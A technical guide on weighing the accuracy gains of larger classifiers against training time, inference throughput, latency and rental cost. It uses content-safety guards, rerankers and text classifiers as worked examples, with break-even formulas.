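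### Two families of content-safety classifiers

Content-safety classifiers, often called guards, screen the requests that people send to a chatbot. They can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and these are very different errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes two guards built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. Their average F1 scores over seven benchmarks are 90.9 and 92.1, a gain of 1.2 points, or about 0.5 points per doubling in size.

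The report is inconsistent about which errors the larger model reduces. In one table it misses fewer harmful requests, but in another table and the abstract it raises fewer false alarms instead. The last two columns of the table below apply each set of rates to a hypothetical million requests, 1% of them harmful.

| Model | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Missed per million | False alarms per million |
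|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 9.5% | 4.3% | 950 | 42,570 |
| 4B, first table | 7.7% | 4.7% | 770 | 46,530 |
| 4B, second table | 9.6% | 3.5% | 960 | 34,650 |

In the first table, the larger model catches 180 more harmful requests and blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones. In the second, it catches 10 fewer harmful requests and blocks about 7,900 fewer harmless ones. The F1 is 92.1 in both. The tables may reflect different thresholds, because the company sets a separate threshold for each category of harm. A team would need to know which table is right to calculate what the larger model is worth.

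Wrong labels also make the gain harder to measure. The company reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and judged that 77% of the requests counted as missed were harmless and had been mislabelled. After corrections, F1 is 95.3 for the small model and 95.9 for the large one, so the gain shrinks to 0.6 points. The review applied the company's own policy, and because it covered only items that the guard seemed to get wrong, it could only raise the guard's scores. It would be fairer to recheck every item on which the two sizes disagree, without showing the reviewer which model gave which answer.

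A larger model barely reduces some errors. The 0.8B model flagged 68.5% of harmless requests translated into Indian and Nepali languages, and the 4B model flagged 60.7%. The company attributes this to limited training data in these languages.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compare the 1.7B and 4B Polyglot guards. Their paper promotes a chip that their company has designed but not yet built, and they argue that the chip makes the larger guard's extra delay negligible. They therefore have an interest in showing that larger guards are worth using. The accuracy results come from public benchmarks and don't depend on the chip.

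The 4B guard gains 0.9 to 1.2 points of F1 over the smaller one across four groups of tests. The researchers also ran both sizes on PHTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful. The table also includes Qwen3Guard, an Alibaba model family that they scored on the same items.

| Guard | Size | F1, English requests | Flagged in PHTest | Flagged in OR-Bench (hardest 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
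| Polyglot | 1.7B | 88.0 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Polyglot | 4B | 88.9 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 88.1 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 89.9 | 23.8% | 82.2% |

The larger Polyglot guard flags half as many of these harmless requests as the smaller one, which its gain of about one point in F1 does not show. The drop is more than five standard errors on the 1,000 OR-Bench items, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation, though a different seed might have produced a different gap. The larger Qwen3Guard gains more F1 over its smaller version than Polyglot does, but it flags more of the OR-Bench requests, so a team can't assume that a larger model will raise fewer false alarms.

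The F1 scores are also slightly inflated. Polyglot and Qwen3Guard can label a request "controversial", and Manohararajah and Thangarasa count that label as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the better score. A deployed guard has to use one rule for all requests. The rates on harmless requests also don't carry over to ordinary traffic, because most real requests don't sound harmful.

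### A checklist before any cost calculation

1. Tune every size with the same number of trials, and choose settings, checkpoints and thresholds without using the test set.
2. Score both sizes on the same test items and run McNemar's test. If items come in groups, such as several from one customer, resample whole groups instead.
3. If the result is unclear, run both models on more unlabelled inputs and label the items where they disagree.
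4. Train each size with at least three seeds, and add more if the standard deviation between seeds is as large as the gain.
5. Recheck the labels of the disagreements without knowing which model gave which answer.
6. Set each size's threshold for the same false-alarm rate, then count missed items and false alarms separately for every class that has its own cost.
7. Take the range of the gain into the cost calculation, and check whether the larger model would still pay for itself at the low end.

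## Measuring training time and inference throughput

A team that has confirmed a gain in accuracy still needs to know how long the larger model takes to train and how fast it runs. Parameter count is a poor predictor of either. Among six models from one family, the largest has 57 times as many weights as the smallest, but it is 8 times slower on one machine and 127 times slower on another.

### The same six models on three machines

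Those speeds come from Hugging Face's 2026 announcement, *Introducing the Ettin Reranker Family*. A reranker scores how well a document answers a search query. Hugging Face built one on each of the six Ettin encoders. Each model reads the query and the document together in a single pass, and a small head turns the result into one score. A classifier with a head does almost the same work on a text of the same length, so its speed should be similar.

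The test paired real search questions with passages cut at 512 tokens, though most passages were much shorter. Each model started with batches of 8 pairs, and the batch size doubled until the machine ran out of memory. The table gives pairs per second at the best batch size on an Nvidia H100 (a data-centre processor), an RTX 3090 (a consumer graphics card) and an Intel desktop processor.

| Size | H100 | RTX 3090 | Desktop processor |
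|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 7,517 | 9,008 | 267.4 |
| 32M | 6,602 | 4,497 | 92.5 |
| 68M | 4,913 | 1,916 | 31.2 |
| 150M | 3,237 | 982 | 14.0 |
| 400M | 1,738 | 429 | 5.2 |
| 1B | 928 | 189 | 2.1 |
| Slowdown, 17M to 1B | 8 times | 48 times | 127 times |

Going from 17M to 32M parameters reduces throughput by 12% on the H100, by half on the RTX 3090 and by 65% on the desktop processor. The reductions are more similar at the top of the range, where going from 400M to 1B cuts throughput by 47%, 56% and 60%.

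The H100 has capacity to spare when it runs a small model. Its time per pair is about 0.12 milliseconds at any model size, plus about 0.001 milliseconds for every million weights, a formula that comes within 16% of all six measured times. The fixed part probably covers work such as preparing the text and starting each calculation. It makes up almost nine tenths of the 17M model's time and about a tenth of the 1B model's. The H100's extra computing power clearly didn't help the 17M model, which ran faster on the RTX 3090, a much weaker card.

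The desktop processor has no idle capacity to absorb the extra work. Its 127-fold slowdown is larger than the ratio of total weights because the small models keep most of their weights in the lookup table, which takes little compute. Outside the table, the 1B encoder has roughly 200 times as many weights as the 17M one. For the same reason, a larger model can be faster than a smaller one from a different family. A 278M reranker from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has a very large multilingual vocabulary, handled 19.2 pairs a second on the desktop processor, against 14.0 for the 150M Ettin model.

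### Memory, batch size and input length

*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) explains that any processor is limited by how many calculations it can do per second and how fast it can fetch numbers from memory. Each step takes at least as long as the slower of the calculating and the fetching. An Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second but fetch only about 2 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it must do about 156 calculations per byte fetched to reach its full calculating speed.

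A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the processor does about two calculations with it (a multiplication and an addition) for each token. A batch therefore needs very roughly 156 tokens before the calculations take longer than fetching the weights. With fewer tokens, the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. A single short message has fewer than 156 tokens, while a batch of 64 messages has far more.

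Batch size can change a comparison between models. Singh and colleagues warn that software that is faster at a batch size of 1 can be slower at 32, so a team should time its models at the batch size it will use.

Processing time often grows more slowly than input length. GLiGuard, a 0.3B encoder that screens requests to chatbots, took 26 milliseconds for a 64-token input and 73 milliseconds for a 1,024-token input, which is 16 times as long. The fixed work again explains part of this. A team cannot rely on speeds measured on search queries to predict speeds on ten-page documents, or vice versa.

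### Serving settings can matter more than size

Hugging Face also ran the six rerankers on the H100 with different settings. The first change stores each number in 16 bits instead of the default 32. The second replaces the standard routine for attention, the step in which each token draws on the others, with FlashAttention 2, which moves less data. The third removes padding, the blank tokens added to shorter texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. The table gives pairs per second.

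| Size | Default, 32-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit and FlashAttention, with padding | 16-bit and FlashAttention, no padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 4,402 | 4,523 | 3,744 | 7,517 |
| 32M | 3,307 | 4,357 | 3,040 | 6,602 |
| 68M | 1,364 | 2,861 | 2,003 | 4,913 |
| 150M | 671 | 1,942 | 1,396 | 3,237 |
| 400M | 266 | 1,113 | 864 | 1,738 |
| 1B | 112 | 630 | 522 | 928 |

With all three changes, the 1B model runs 8.3 times faster than at default settings, and the 17M model runs 1.7 times faster. The 1B model is then 8 times slower than the 17M model, compared with 39 times slower when both use default settings and 67 times slower when only the 17M model has the changes. Each size therefore needs to be timed at its own best settings, just as each needs its own tuning before an accuracy comparison.

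The 16-bit format accounts for most of the 1B model's gain but almost none of the 17M model's, because faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the fixed work. Hugging Face also credits the format's lower memory use, which allows larger batches. But peak memory stayed below 5 GB on an 80 GB card, so faster arithmetic is probably the main reason. Singh and colleagues give the A100's peak as 19.5 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak.

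FlashAttention on its own made every model slower than the 16-bit setting, because it has to convert padded inputs to its own format and still computes the padding. Removing the padding then raised throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times. Two rerankers from other companies, also with 150M weights and very similar designs, processed only about 1,410 pairs a second on the H100, compared with 3,237 for the Ettin model. Their software left the padding in. On the desktop processor, which can't use any of these changes, the three models ran at nearly the same speed.

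The choice of software can affect a model's accuracy as well as its speed. Singh and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that ran ResNet-152, an image classifier, on a small Nvidia computer with five software packages. One image took 2.3 milliseconds with TensorRT, Nvidia's own package, and 285 milliseconds with ONNX Runtime. Accuracy ranged from 72.0% to 76.6%. That spread is larger than the gain from the last doubling of size in any of the model families compared earlier, so a team should measure a model's accuracy again after changing how it runs.

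### Throughput and latency under load

The fastest setup for one input is not always the fastest for a large batch. In the same ResNet-152 experiment, TensorRT processed a single image in 2.3 milliseconds and PyTorch in 9.2, but PyTorch's peak throughput was higher, at 932 images a second compared with 652. TensorRT needs more memory, which limits the batch size.

A user also waits for more than the model. The delay includes time in a queue, preparing the text, waiting for a batch to fill, running the model and returning the answer. The queue grows quickly as the machine gets busier. If requests arrive at random and the machine handles them one at a time, Singh and colleagues approximate the average wait as

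response time = T / (1 − u)

T is the time the model takes to process one request, and u is the fraction of time the machine is busy, which equals the arrival rate times T. The average response time, including waiting, is 2T when u is 50% and 10T when u is 90%.

Suppose 50 requests arrive each second. A model that takes 10 milliseconds per request keeps the machine busy half the time, and the average response takes 20 milliseconds. A larger model that takes 18 milliseconds per request keeps it busy 90% of the time, and the average response takes 180 milliseconds. Processing a request takes 1.8 times as long, but the average response takes nine times as long. The formula assumes that processing times vary a lot from request to request. If every request takes the same time, which is closer to how a classifier with a head behaves, the time spent queuing is half as long, and the average responses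 take 15 and 99 milliseconds.

Averages also hide the slowest requests. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) measured the time from request to response for fine-tuned encoders on Google's cloud service, and reported the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles over three training seeds. This is a useful way to time a live service, because a delay that affects only one request in a hundred can still break a promise to users about response time.

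### Writing the verdict or scoring the classes

A classifier with a classification head needs one forward pass per input, while a generative model that writes its verdict needs another pass for every token after the first. Each extra pass reads all the weights from memory to process one token per text, which is the slow case described above.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares an encoder with three guard models that generate their verdicts as text, all run on one A100 in 16-bit format. Latency was measured on one input at a time, and throughput on inputs of 256 tokens.

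| Guard | Size | Latency, 64 tokens | Latency, 1,024 tokens | Inputs per second, batch of 1 | Inputs per second, batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 26 ms | 73 ms | 34 | 253 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 421 ms | 454 ms | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 426 ms | 486 ms | 2.5 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 85 ms | 314 ms | 11.3 | 19.6 |

On short inputs, ShieldGemma 27B answers five times faster than Qwen3Guard 4B and 8B because it generates a single token, yes or no, while the Qwen3Guard models generate a short structured verdict. The Qwen3Guard models' latency hardly changes with input length, so nearly all of it must come from generating the output. ShieldGemma spends most of its time processing the input, so its latency almost quadruples between the shortest and longest inputs.

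GLiGuard has one-ninetieth as many weights as ShieldGemma but is only about three times faster on short inputs, so much of its speed advantage over the Qwen guards comes from answering in one pass rather than from its size. Its average F1 on harmful requests was 87.7, one point below that of the 8B Qwen3Guard.

Zaratiana and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, which makes GLiGuard, and ran the other guards with a general-purpose library. Software built for serving generative models would probably have narrowed the gap. The 4B model's throughput is also suspicious, since it doesn't rise with batch size while the 8B model's rises more than sevenfold. A fault in the test is a more likely cause than anything about the model.

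The speed difference between the two methods is smaller when they are compared on the same models. Yousefiramandi and Cooney timed both on patent texts using an Nvidia L4, a 24 GB card. Llama 3.2 1B classified 4.5 documents a second with a classification head and 3.5 when it generated the label as text. Mistral 7B classified 0.73 and 0.23 documents a second on one set of patents, but the two methods were about equally fast on another. ModernBERT, a 149M-parameter encoder, classified 93 documents a second.

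That makes the encoder about 20 times faster than a generative model with 8 times its weights, even when both use a head. This probably overstates the real gap. The 1B Llama processed 11.4 documents a second during training but fewer during prediction, which takes less work per document, so its prediction runs were probably set up badly. A team that finds a model slower at predicting than at training should check for a setup fault, such as running one document at a time.

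### Training time

The time for one fine-tuning run is

training time = examples × epochs / training throughput

Model size and input length affect training time by changing the throughput. The next table gives estimated training times for a hypothetical job with 10,000 patents and three epochs (passes over the training examples), based on the training speeds that Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured on the L4. The generative models use LoRA and a classification head.

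| Model | Size | Documents per second | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 149M | 24.6 | 20 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2B | 11.4 | 44 minutes | 5.9 hours |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2B | 3.0 | 2.7 hours | 22 hours |
| Mistral | 7.2B | 1.3 | 6.2 hours | 50 hours |

Eight runs is a modest plan, with five to try different learning rates and then three with the best rate and different seeds. For the 7B model, a search over 160 combinations, like the one for the Ettin encoders, would take about 41 days on this card.

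Some runs also fail. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained the 3B Llama four times on each of two datasets, four of the eight runs ended with an F1 below 0.5, and they left those runs out of their averages. A team may have to train such a model six times to get three good runs.

A team can shorten tuning by using part of its data. Hugging Face chose the learning rate for each reranker on about 15% of the training examples, and those rates worked on the full set without further tuning. Five trials on 15% of the data take three quarters as long as one full run, which would cut the eight runs above to the equivalent of 3.75. The rerankers were trained on 143 million examples, so a team with only a few thousand may find results on 15% too noisy to choose a rate. The best rate for the 1B model was 80 times lower than for the 17M one, so a rate tuned on a small model can't simply be reused on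 a large one.

### Larger images and fuller training

In *A Large-Scale Study on the Accuracy vs Cost Trade-offs*, Rios, Surya and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 experiments on telling apart similar things, such as bird species or car models. They used nine pretrained image models and 17 datasets, tried five learning rates, and then repeated the training with several seeds.

Raising the image width from 224 to 384 pixels increased training time by up to 217% and cut throughput by up to 82%. Accuracy rose by at most 26% relative to its starting value. The larger image has 2.9 times as many pixels, so training that takes up to 3.2 times as long is about what one would expect. Throughput changed by a larger factor, falling to less than a fifth of its starting value. One likely reason is that some of the models compare every patch of the image with every other, so the work grows faster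 than the number of patches.

These are the largest changes across all models and datasets and may come from different experiments, so a typical team would see smaller changes. When the researchers trained only the classification head, higher resolution sometimes lowered accuracy.

Training the whole model instead of only the head took up to 279% more time and raised accuracy by up to 60% in relative terms, with almost no effect on throughput. For a team with many inputs to classify, the extra training time is much better than the slower inference that comes with higher resolution, because the team trains the model only once.

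### Cost per million items

Throughput becomes a price through the hourly rent:

cost per million = 1,000,000 × hourly price / (3,600 × throughput × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the machine's capacity that the team uses. In mid-October 2026, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed a machine with one H100 at $4.29 an hour. The table applies that price to the rerankers.

| Size | Best settings, 100% used | Best settings, 50% used | Default settings, 100% used |
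|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | $0.16 | $0.32 | $0.27 |
| 32M | $0.18 | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| 68M | $0.24 | $0.49 | $0.87 |
| 150M | $0.37 | $0.74 | $1.78 |
| 400M | $0.69 | $1.37 | $4.48 |
| 1B | $1.28 | $2.57 | $10.64 |

The 150M model costs more per million at default settings than the 1B model does at its best settings. Going from 400M to 1B adds $0.60 per million if the team tunes the settings for both models and $6.16 if it tunes neither.

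Rental prices change quickly and vary between companies. Nebius, another cloud provider, charged $2.95 an hour for an H100 from 1 October 2025, or $1.25 for a machine it could take back at short notice. Its undated price list, *AI Cloud pricing*, gives $4.50. A different price for the same machine changes the cost of every model size by the same factor, so the cost ratios between sizes stay the same.

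At low utilisation, model size can have almost no effect on inference cost. A service that receives ten requests a second uses about 1% of an H100 with the 1B model and much less with the 17M one. The team pays for the whole GPU hour in both cases, so either model costs about $119 per million requests.

A smaller model therefore saves money mainly by running on a cheaper machine. The desktop processor in the speed tests handled 14 pairs a second with the 150M model and 5.2 with the 400M one. Nebius rents 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory for about $0.29 an hour. If those processors matched the desktop chip, serving ten requests a second would cost about $8 per million requests with any model up to 150M. The 400M model would need at least two such machines.

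A limit on response time lowers the utilisation a team can reach. Under the queuing formula above, a team that wants an average response within 50 milliseconds can keep the machine 80% busy if the model takes 10 milliseconds per request, but only 50% busy if it takes 25. The faster model then handles 80 requests a second and the slower one 20, so the slower model costs four times as much per request although it takes only 2.5 times as long to run.

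### A measurement protocol

1. Drop any size that doesn't fit in the machine's memory or misses the minimum accuracy. Singh and colleagues recommend this order because timing takes the most work.
2. Time the remaining sizes on the machine that will run them, with a sample of real inputs at their natural lengths.
3. For each size, try the 16-bit format, the available attention routines and the removal of padding. Keep the fastest combination and check that accuracy has not changed.
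4. To measure throughput, run a few batches to warm up, then double the batch size until memory runs out. Take the median of three timed passes at each batch size and keep the best.
5. To measure latency, send at least 1,000 requests at the busiest rate expected and record the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the full delay, including queuing.
6. Time a few hundred training steps for each size, work out the length of a full run, and multiply by the number of tuning trials and seeds. Allow for failed runs.
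7. Write down the hardware, software versions, number format and batch size. An update to the software can change speed by 10% to 30%, so repeat the test after one.
8. Calculate the cost per million with the current price and the utilisation the service can really reach, and put the date next to the result.

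## Deciding whether the gain is worth the cost

Once a team has checked that the accuracy gain is statistically sound and measured the cost per million items, it can choose a size. It first drops every model that breaks a hard limit on latency, memory or hardware, and then every model that another candidate beats on both accuracy and cost. Finally, it starts with the cheapest remaining model and moves to a more expensive one only if avoiding the additional errors is worth more than the extra cost.

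### Hard limits

Hard limits come first because no gain in accuracy makes up for breaking one. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* gives an example. The study fine-tuned the encoders DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and ran each on two virtual processors in Google's cloud. It compared them with two large generative models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted without fine-tuning.

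Suppose a product has to answer 95% of requests within a second. DistilBERT (519 milliseconds at the 95th percentile) and GPT-4o (546) are fast enough, but BERT (1,122), RoBERTa (1,467) and Claude (1,869) are not. RoBERTa is the most accurate of the encoders, but the team cannot use it on these processors. The team could rent a faster machine and test whether RoBERTa meets the limit there.

### Dropping models off the Pareto frontier

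A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and better on at least one. A model off the frontier is never the right choice, because switching to some other candidate would improve one measure without worsening the other.

Dropping models that fall off the speed-accuracy frontier seldom removes anything within a single family, since the larger sizes are nearly always slower and more accurate. It is more useful when a team has candidates from several families. Hugging Face timed 19 rerankers on an H100 and scored them on NanoBEIR, a test of search quality with a maximum score of 1. Twelve of the 19 are off the frontier. For example, a 568M model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence scores 0.697 at 1,569 pairs a second, while the 150M Ettin reranker scores 0.709 at 3,237. The other seven are the six Ettin sizes and the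 1.54B model that Hugging Face used to train them.

Which models are on the frontier depends on the machine. On the H100, Alibaba's 150M reranker, which scores 0.702, is off the frontier because the 150M Ettin model is more accurate and more than twice as fast. On the desktop processor, Alibaba's model stays on the frontier because it is slightly faster than Ettin, at 14.7 pairs a second against 14.0.

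A model's lead also depends on the test. The 1.54B model leads the 1B Ettin reranker by 0.008 on NanoBEIR but by only 0.0001 on a larger search benchmark, and it takes 2.4 times as long per pair. A team should treat a lead smaller than the measurement error as a tie. Otherwise, the accuracy-cost frontier will include models that scored higher only by chance.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, plotted the frontier of accuracy against inference time for much smaller models. The task is to decide whether a line on a shop receipt belongs to a category used to measure inflation, such as milk, and to reject lookalikes such as coconut milk. Each of six categories had 1,650 computer-generated product names. Beskorovainyi trained seven models from scratch on five random splits and timed them on one processor thread.

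| Model | F1 | Items per second | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single words | 96.6 | 191,300 | Yes |
| Small neural network on single words | 97.7 | 143,900 | Yes |
| Logistic regression on strings of 3 to 5 characters | 99.7 | 41,500 | Yes |
| Logistic regression on words and word pairs | 96.7 | 131,100 | No |
| Logistic regression on runs of up to three words | 96.5 | 113,500 | No |
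| Convolutional network | 96.2 | 103,400 | No |
| LSTM (a network that reads the words in order) | 95.7 | 74,000 | No |

The two deep models that read words in order and a fine-tuned DistilBERT are all off the frontier. DistilBERT reached 99.3 but ran about 460 times slower than the character model on the same processor.

The data favoured the winning character model because Beskorovainyi's generator removed and swapped letters within words, which hurts a model that looks up whole words much more than one that reads short strings of characters. When the generator added noise at the level of words instead, the character model's lead over the other logistic regressions fell from about 3 points to 0.5. Undertraining can also lead to the wrong models being dropped from an accuracy-cost frontier. An earlier version of the study stopped training the two deep models after eight passes over the data,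 which lowered their scores by about 1.5 points each and made them look clearly worse than the word-based models. With full training, the difference was too inconsistent to show which was better.

### The break-even rule

The frontier can't choose between a cheap model that makes more mistakes and an expensive one that makes fewer. That takes a price for mistakes. For two neighbouring models, let

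- V be the number of items the model will classify in its lifetime,
- Δe the fall in the error rate, as a fraction,
- L the average loss from one error, in dollars,
- Δk the extra inference cost per item,
- ΔF the extra one-off cost of tuning, testing and installing the larger model.

On an average item the larger model avoids Δe errors, which saves Δe × L, and costs Δk more to run. Over V items the net saving has to cover the one-off cost, so the larger model pays when

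V × (Δe × L − Δk) > ΔF

Solving for L gives the break-even error cost:

L = (Δk + ΔF / V) / Δe

Solving for V gives the break-even volume:

V = ΔF / (Δe × L − Δk)

If the reduction in error rate times the cost of an error (Δe × L) is less than the added inference cost per item (Δk), the larger model costs more per item than it saves on average, whatever the volume. At very high volumes, the break-even cost of an error is Δk / Δe.

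L is the average cost of an error, including errors nobody notices. If one error in ten leads to a 50-cent correction and the other nine do no harm, L is 5 cents. A team that retrains every quarter pays ΔF every quarter, so its V is the volume between retrainings.

### The step from 400M to 1B

The 1B Ettin encoder scores 0.8 points higher than the 400M one on the GLUE average, so Δe is 0.008, or 8,000 fewer errors per million items. On an H100, the 1B reranker takes 502 seconds longer per million pairs than the 400M one. The cost of that extra time depends on the H100's rental price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals and the median of 36 advertised rates. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a rate for H100s that customers reserve in advance, which applies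 until an update due in October 2026. The table leaves out one-off costs.

| Price | Per H100 hour | Extra cost per million items | Break-even cost of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $0.38 | $0.05 |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $0.49 | $0.06 |
| Lambda | $4.29 | $0.60 | $0.07 |
| Reserved, US regions (AWS) | $5.19 | $0.72 | $0.09 |

The most expensive H100 costs nearly twice as much as the cheapest, but this difference barely affects the decision. At $2.74, the larger model pays for itself once an error costs more than $0.00005. If a worker paid $20 an hour needs 30 seconds to correct an error, the error costs 17 cents, about 3,500 times the threshold.

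In this example, the accuracy gain comes from GLUE's short language tasks, but the speeds come from matching search queries to passages. On MNLI alone, the same step adds 0.5 points, which raises the break-even cost of 1,000 errors from 5 cents to 8. Longer or shorter texts would also change the extra cost. These differences don't change the decision when errors plausibly cost thousands of times the break-even amount, but a team whose errors cost a hundredth of a cent each would have to measure both the accuracy gain and the extra cost on its own data.

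Moving to the larger model costs far more on a processor without a graphics card. The desktop chip takes 79 more hours to process a million items with the larger model. Nebius charges $0.29 an hour for 16 virtual processors, so the extra time costs $23 per million items, and the larger model breaks even if 1,000 errors cost $2.86. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports Google's rates on 22 January 2026, which come to $1.67 an hour for the same number of processors and 32 GB of memory. At that price, the break-even point rises to $16 per 1,000 errors, or 1.6 cents each. Many errors cost less than that, such as filing an article that nobody opens under the wrong topic.

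One-off costs usually matter more than inference costs on the H100. The next table gives the break-even volume if the larger model needs an extra $200 of tuning, which is about 73 hours of H100 time at $2.74 per hour.

| Loss per error | H100 at $2.74 an hour | Desktop processor at $0.29 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | 480 million items | Never |
| $0.001 | 26 million | Never |
| $0.01 | 2.5 million | 3.5 million |
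| $0.10 | 250,000 | 257,000 |
| $1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

Once an error costs 10 cents or more, the two columns nearly agree, because inference is a negligible part of the sum. The break-even volume is then the number of items needed to avoid $200 worth of errors. Including two days of an engineer's time would raise ΔF to about $2,000 and multiply all these volumes by about ten.

### Generative models, and a trap in comparing neighbours

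Inference cost matters for generative models with billions of weights. In the Mastercard study of card transactions, the 4B Qwen model takes 237 more hours than the 2B one to process a million records. At the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the extra time would cost about $650, around 1,700 times the cost of the encoder step. This is an upper limit, because the tests ran on a desktop machine that surely costs less than an H100. The larger model gets 21,000 fewer records wrong per million, so it is worth the extra cost when a wrong record costs more than about 3 cents.

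These figures also show how comparing neighbouring models can go wrong. Of the study's seven models, only the 8B Llama is off the frontier, because the 4B Qwen is faster and gets slightly more records right. The table lists the other six from cheapest to most expensive and gives the break-even cost of a wrong record for each step, again at $2.74 an hour.

| Model | Records fully correct | Seconds per record | Break-even cost against the model above |
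|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | 73.1% | 0.24 | – |
| Gemma 1B | 85.2% | 0.45 | $0.001 |
| Qwen 0.8B | 87.6% | 0.54 | $0.003 |
| Qwen 2B | 89.6% | 0.79 | $0.010 |
| Gemma 4B | 90.0% | 1.59 | $0.15 |
| Qwen 4B | 91.7% | 1.64 | $0.002 |

If a wrong record costs 5 cents, Qwen 4B is worth using, because it is worth its extra cost whenever an error costs more than 3 cents. A team that compares each model only with the next one in the table would miss it. The team would stop at Qwen 2B, because the next model, Gemma 4B, is worth using only when an error costs more than 15 cents. Gemma 4B is on the frontier only because it is 3% faster than Qwen 4B, and it is not the best choice at any error cost.

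The break-even cost should rise from one step to the next. Where it falls, as it does at Qwen 4B, the team should delete the preceding model, here Gemma 4B, and recompute the step from the model before that. Deleting Gemma 4B loses nothing, because a team could send 94% of its records to Qwen 4B and the rest, chosen at random, to Qwen 2B. This would take the same time as Gemma 4B and get about 91.6% of records right instead of 90.0%.

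Gemma 4B's lead over Qwen 2B is also only about five records out of 1,213, so a team that ignored leads within measurement error would have dropped Gemma 4B earlier.

The same arithmetic mostly settles the choice among the receipt classifiers. The character model needs 17 more seconds of one processor thread per million items than the small neural network, which costs $0.0004 at Google's rate. In the test it made about six fewer errors per 330 items, or roughly 17,000 fewer per million. The production system behind the study handles tens of millions of lines a day, and at 50 million lines the character model would cost about 2 cents a day more. Beskorovainyi describes the choice between the frontier models as a real trade-off, which is true for throughput, but the difference in cost is very small.

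DistilBERT would cost $0.29 per million items at that rate. If it classified one more real receipt item in a hundred correctly than the character model, it would cover its cost once each error cost $0.00003. Test sets can be a very poor guide to accuracy on real data. Beskorovainyi cites a model that was 97.4% accurate on labelled products but correctly coded only 41.4% of spending on products that nobody had labelled in advance. Running DistilBERT on a sample of real data before dismissing it would be an inexpensive check.

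### When latency or capacity decides first

On a graphics processor, the larger encoder is nearly always worth the extra money. If an error costs one cent, the 1B model avoids $80 of errors per million items for about 40 cents of extra rent. Teams more often rule it out because they have too few machines or a limit on response time than because of cost.

Suppose a service receives 500 items a second on average and 1,500 at its busiest. One H100 can run the 400M model and would be 86% busy at the peak. The 1B model needs a second card, which adds $24,000 a year at $2.74 an hour. The service classifies 15.8 billion items a year, so the larger model avoids 126 million errors. The break-even cost is therefore 19 cents per 1,000 errors, which is four times the earlier figure but still tiny.

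However, the second card may not be available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When a team can't get more cards, the rental price understates what card-hours are worth, so the team should work out what each of its systems would gain from the same card-hours.

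Latency can rule out the larger model even when one card has enough capacity. At 800 requests a second, the 400M model keeps an H100 46% busy and the 1B model keeps it 86% busy. Under the queuing formula given earlier, the smaller model's average response time is about twice its own processing time, and the larger model's is about seven times its own. The formula is for a server that handles requests one at a time, so it is only a rough guide for a service that batches them.

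At low volumes, cost rises most when a larger model needs a more expensive machine. At ten requests a second, moving from the 150M encoder on the $0.29 machine to the 1B encoder on an H100 costs $2.45 more an hour. The larger model scores 2.7 points higher on GLUE, which means about 970 fewer errors an hour. The upgrade pays for itself only if every 1,000 errors cost at least $2.50. That is 50 times the threshold for moving from the 400M to the 1B encoder on a GPU the team keeps busy.

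### Misses and false alarms

A single loss per error is too crude when a miss and a false alarm have very different consequences. If M is the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, Δe × L in the rule becomes

Δm × M + Δa × A

where Δm and Δa are the falls in misses and false alarms per item classified. One of them can be negative, because a larger model may reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

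There are two conflicting sets of error rates for the HaloGuard content filters. In the first set, the 4B filter misses less than the 0.8B one but raises more false alarms. Ignoring inference costs, it is better only if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. In the second set the trade-off is reversed, and the 4B filter is better unless a miss is more than 792 times as bad. For a company that considers a miss 100 times as bad, the larger filter is therefore better whichever set is right. If the company considers a miss only 10 times as bad, the larger filter is better only if the second set is right.

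The two costs also determine the threshold. If p is the probability that an item is harmful, letting it through costs p × M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × A. Flagging is cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

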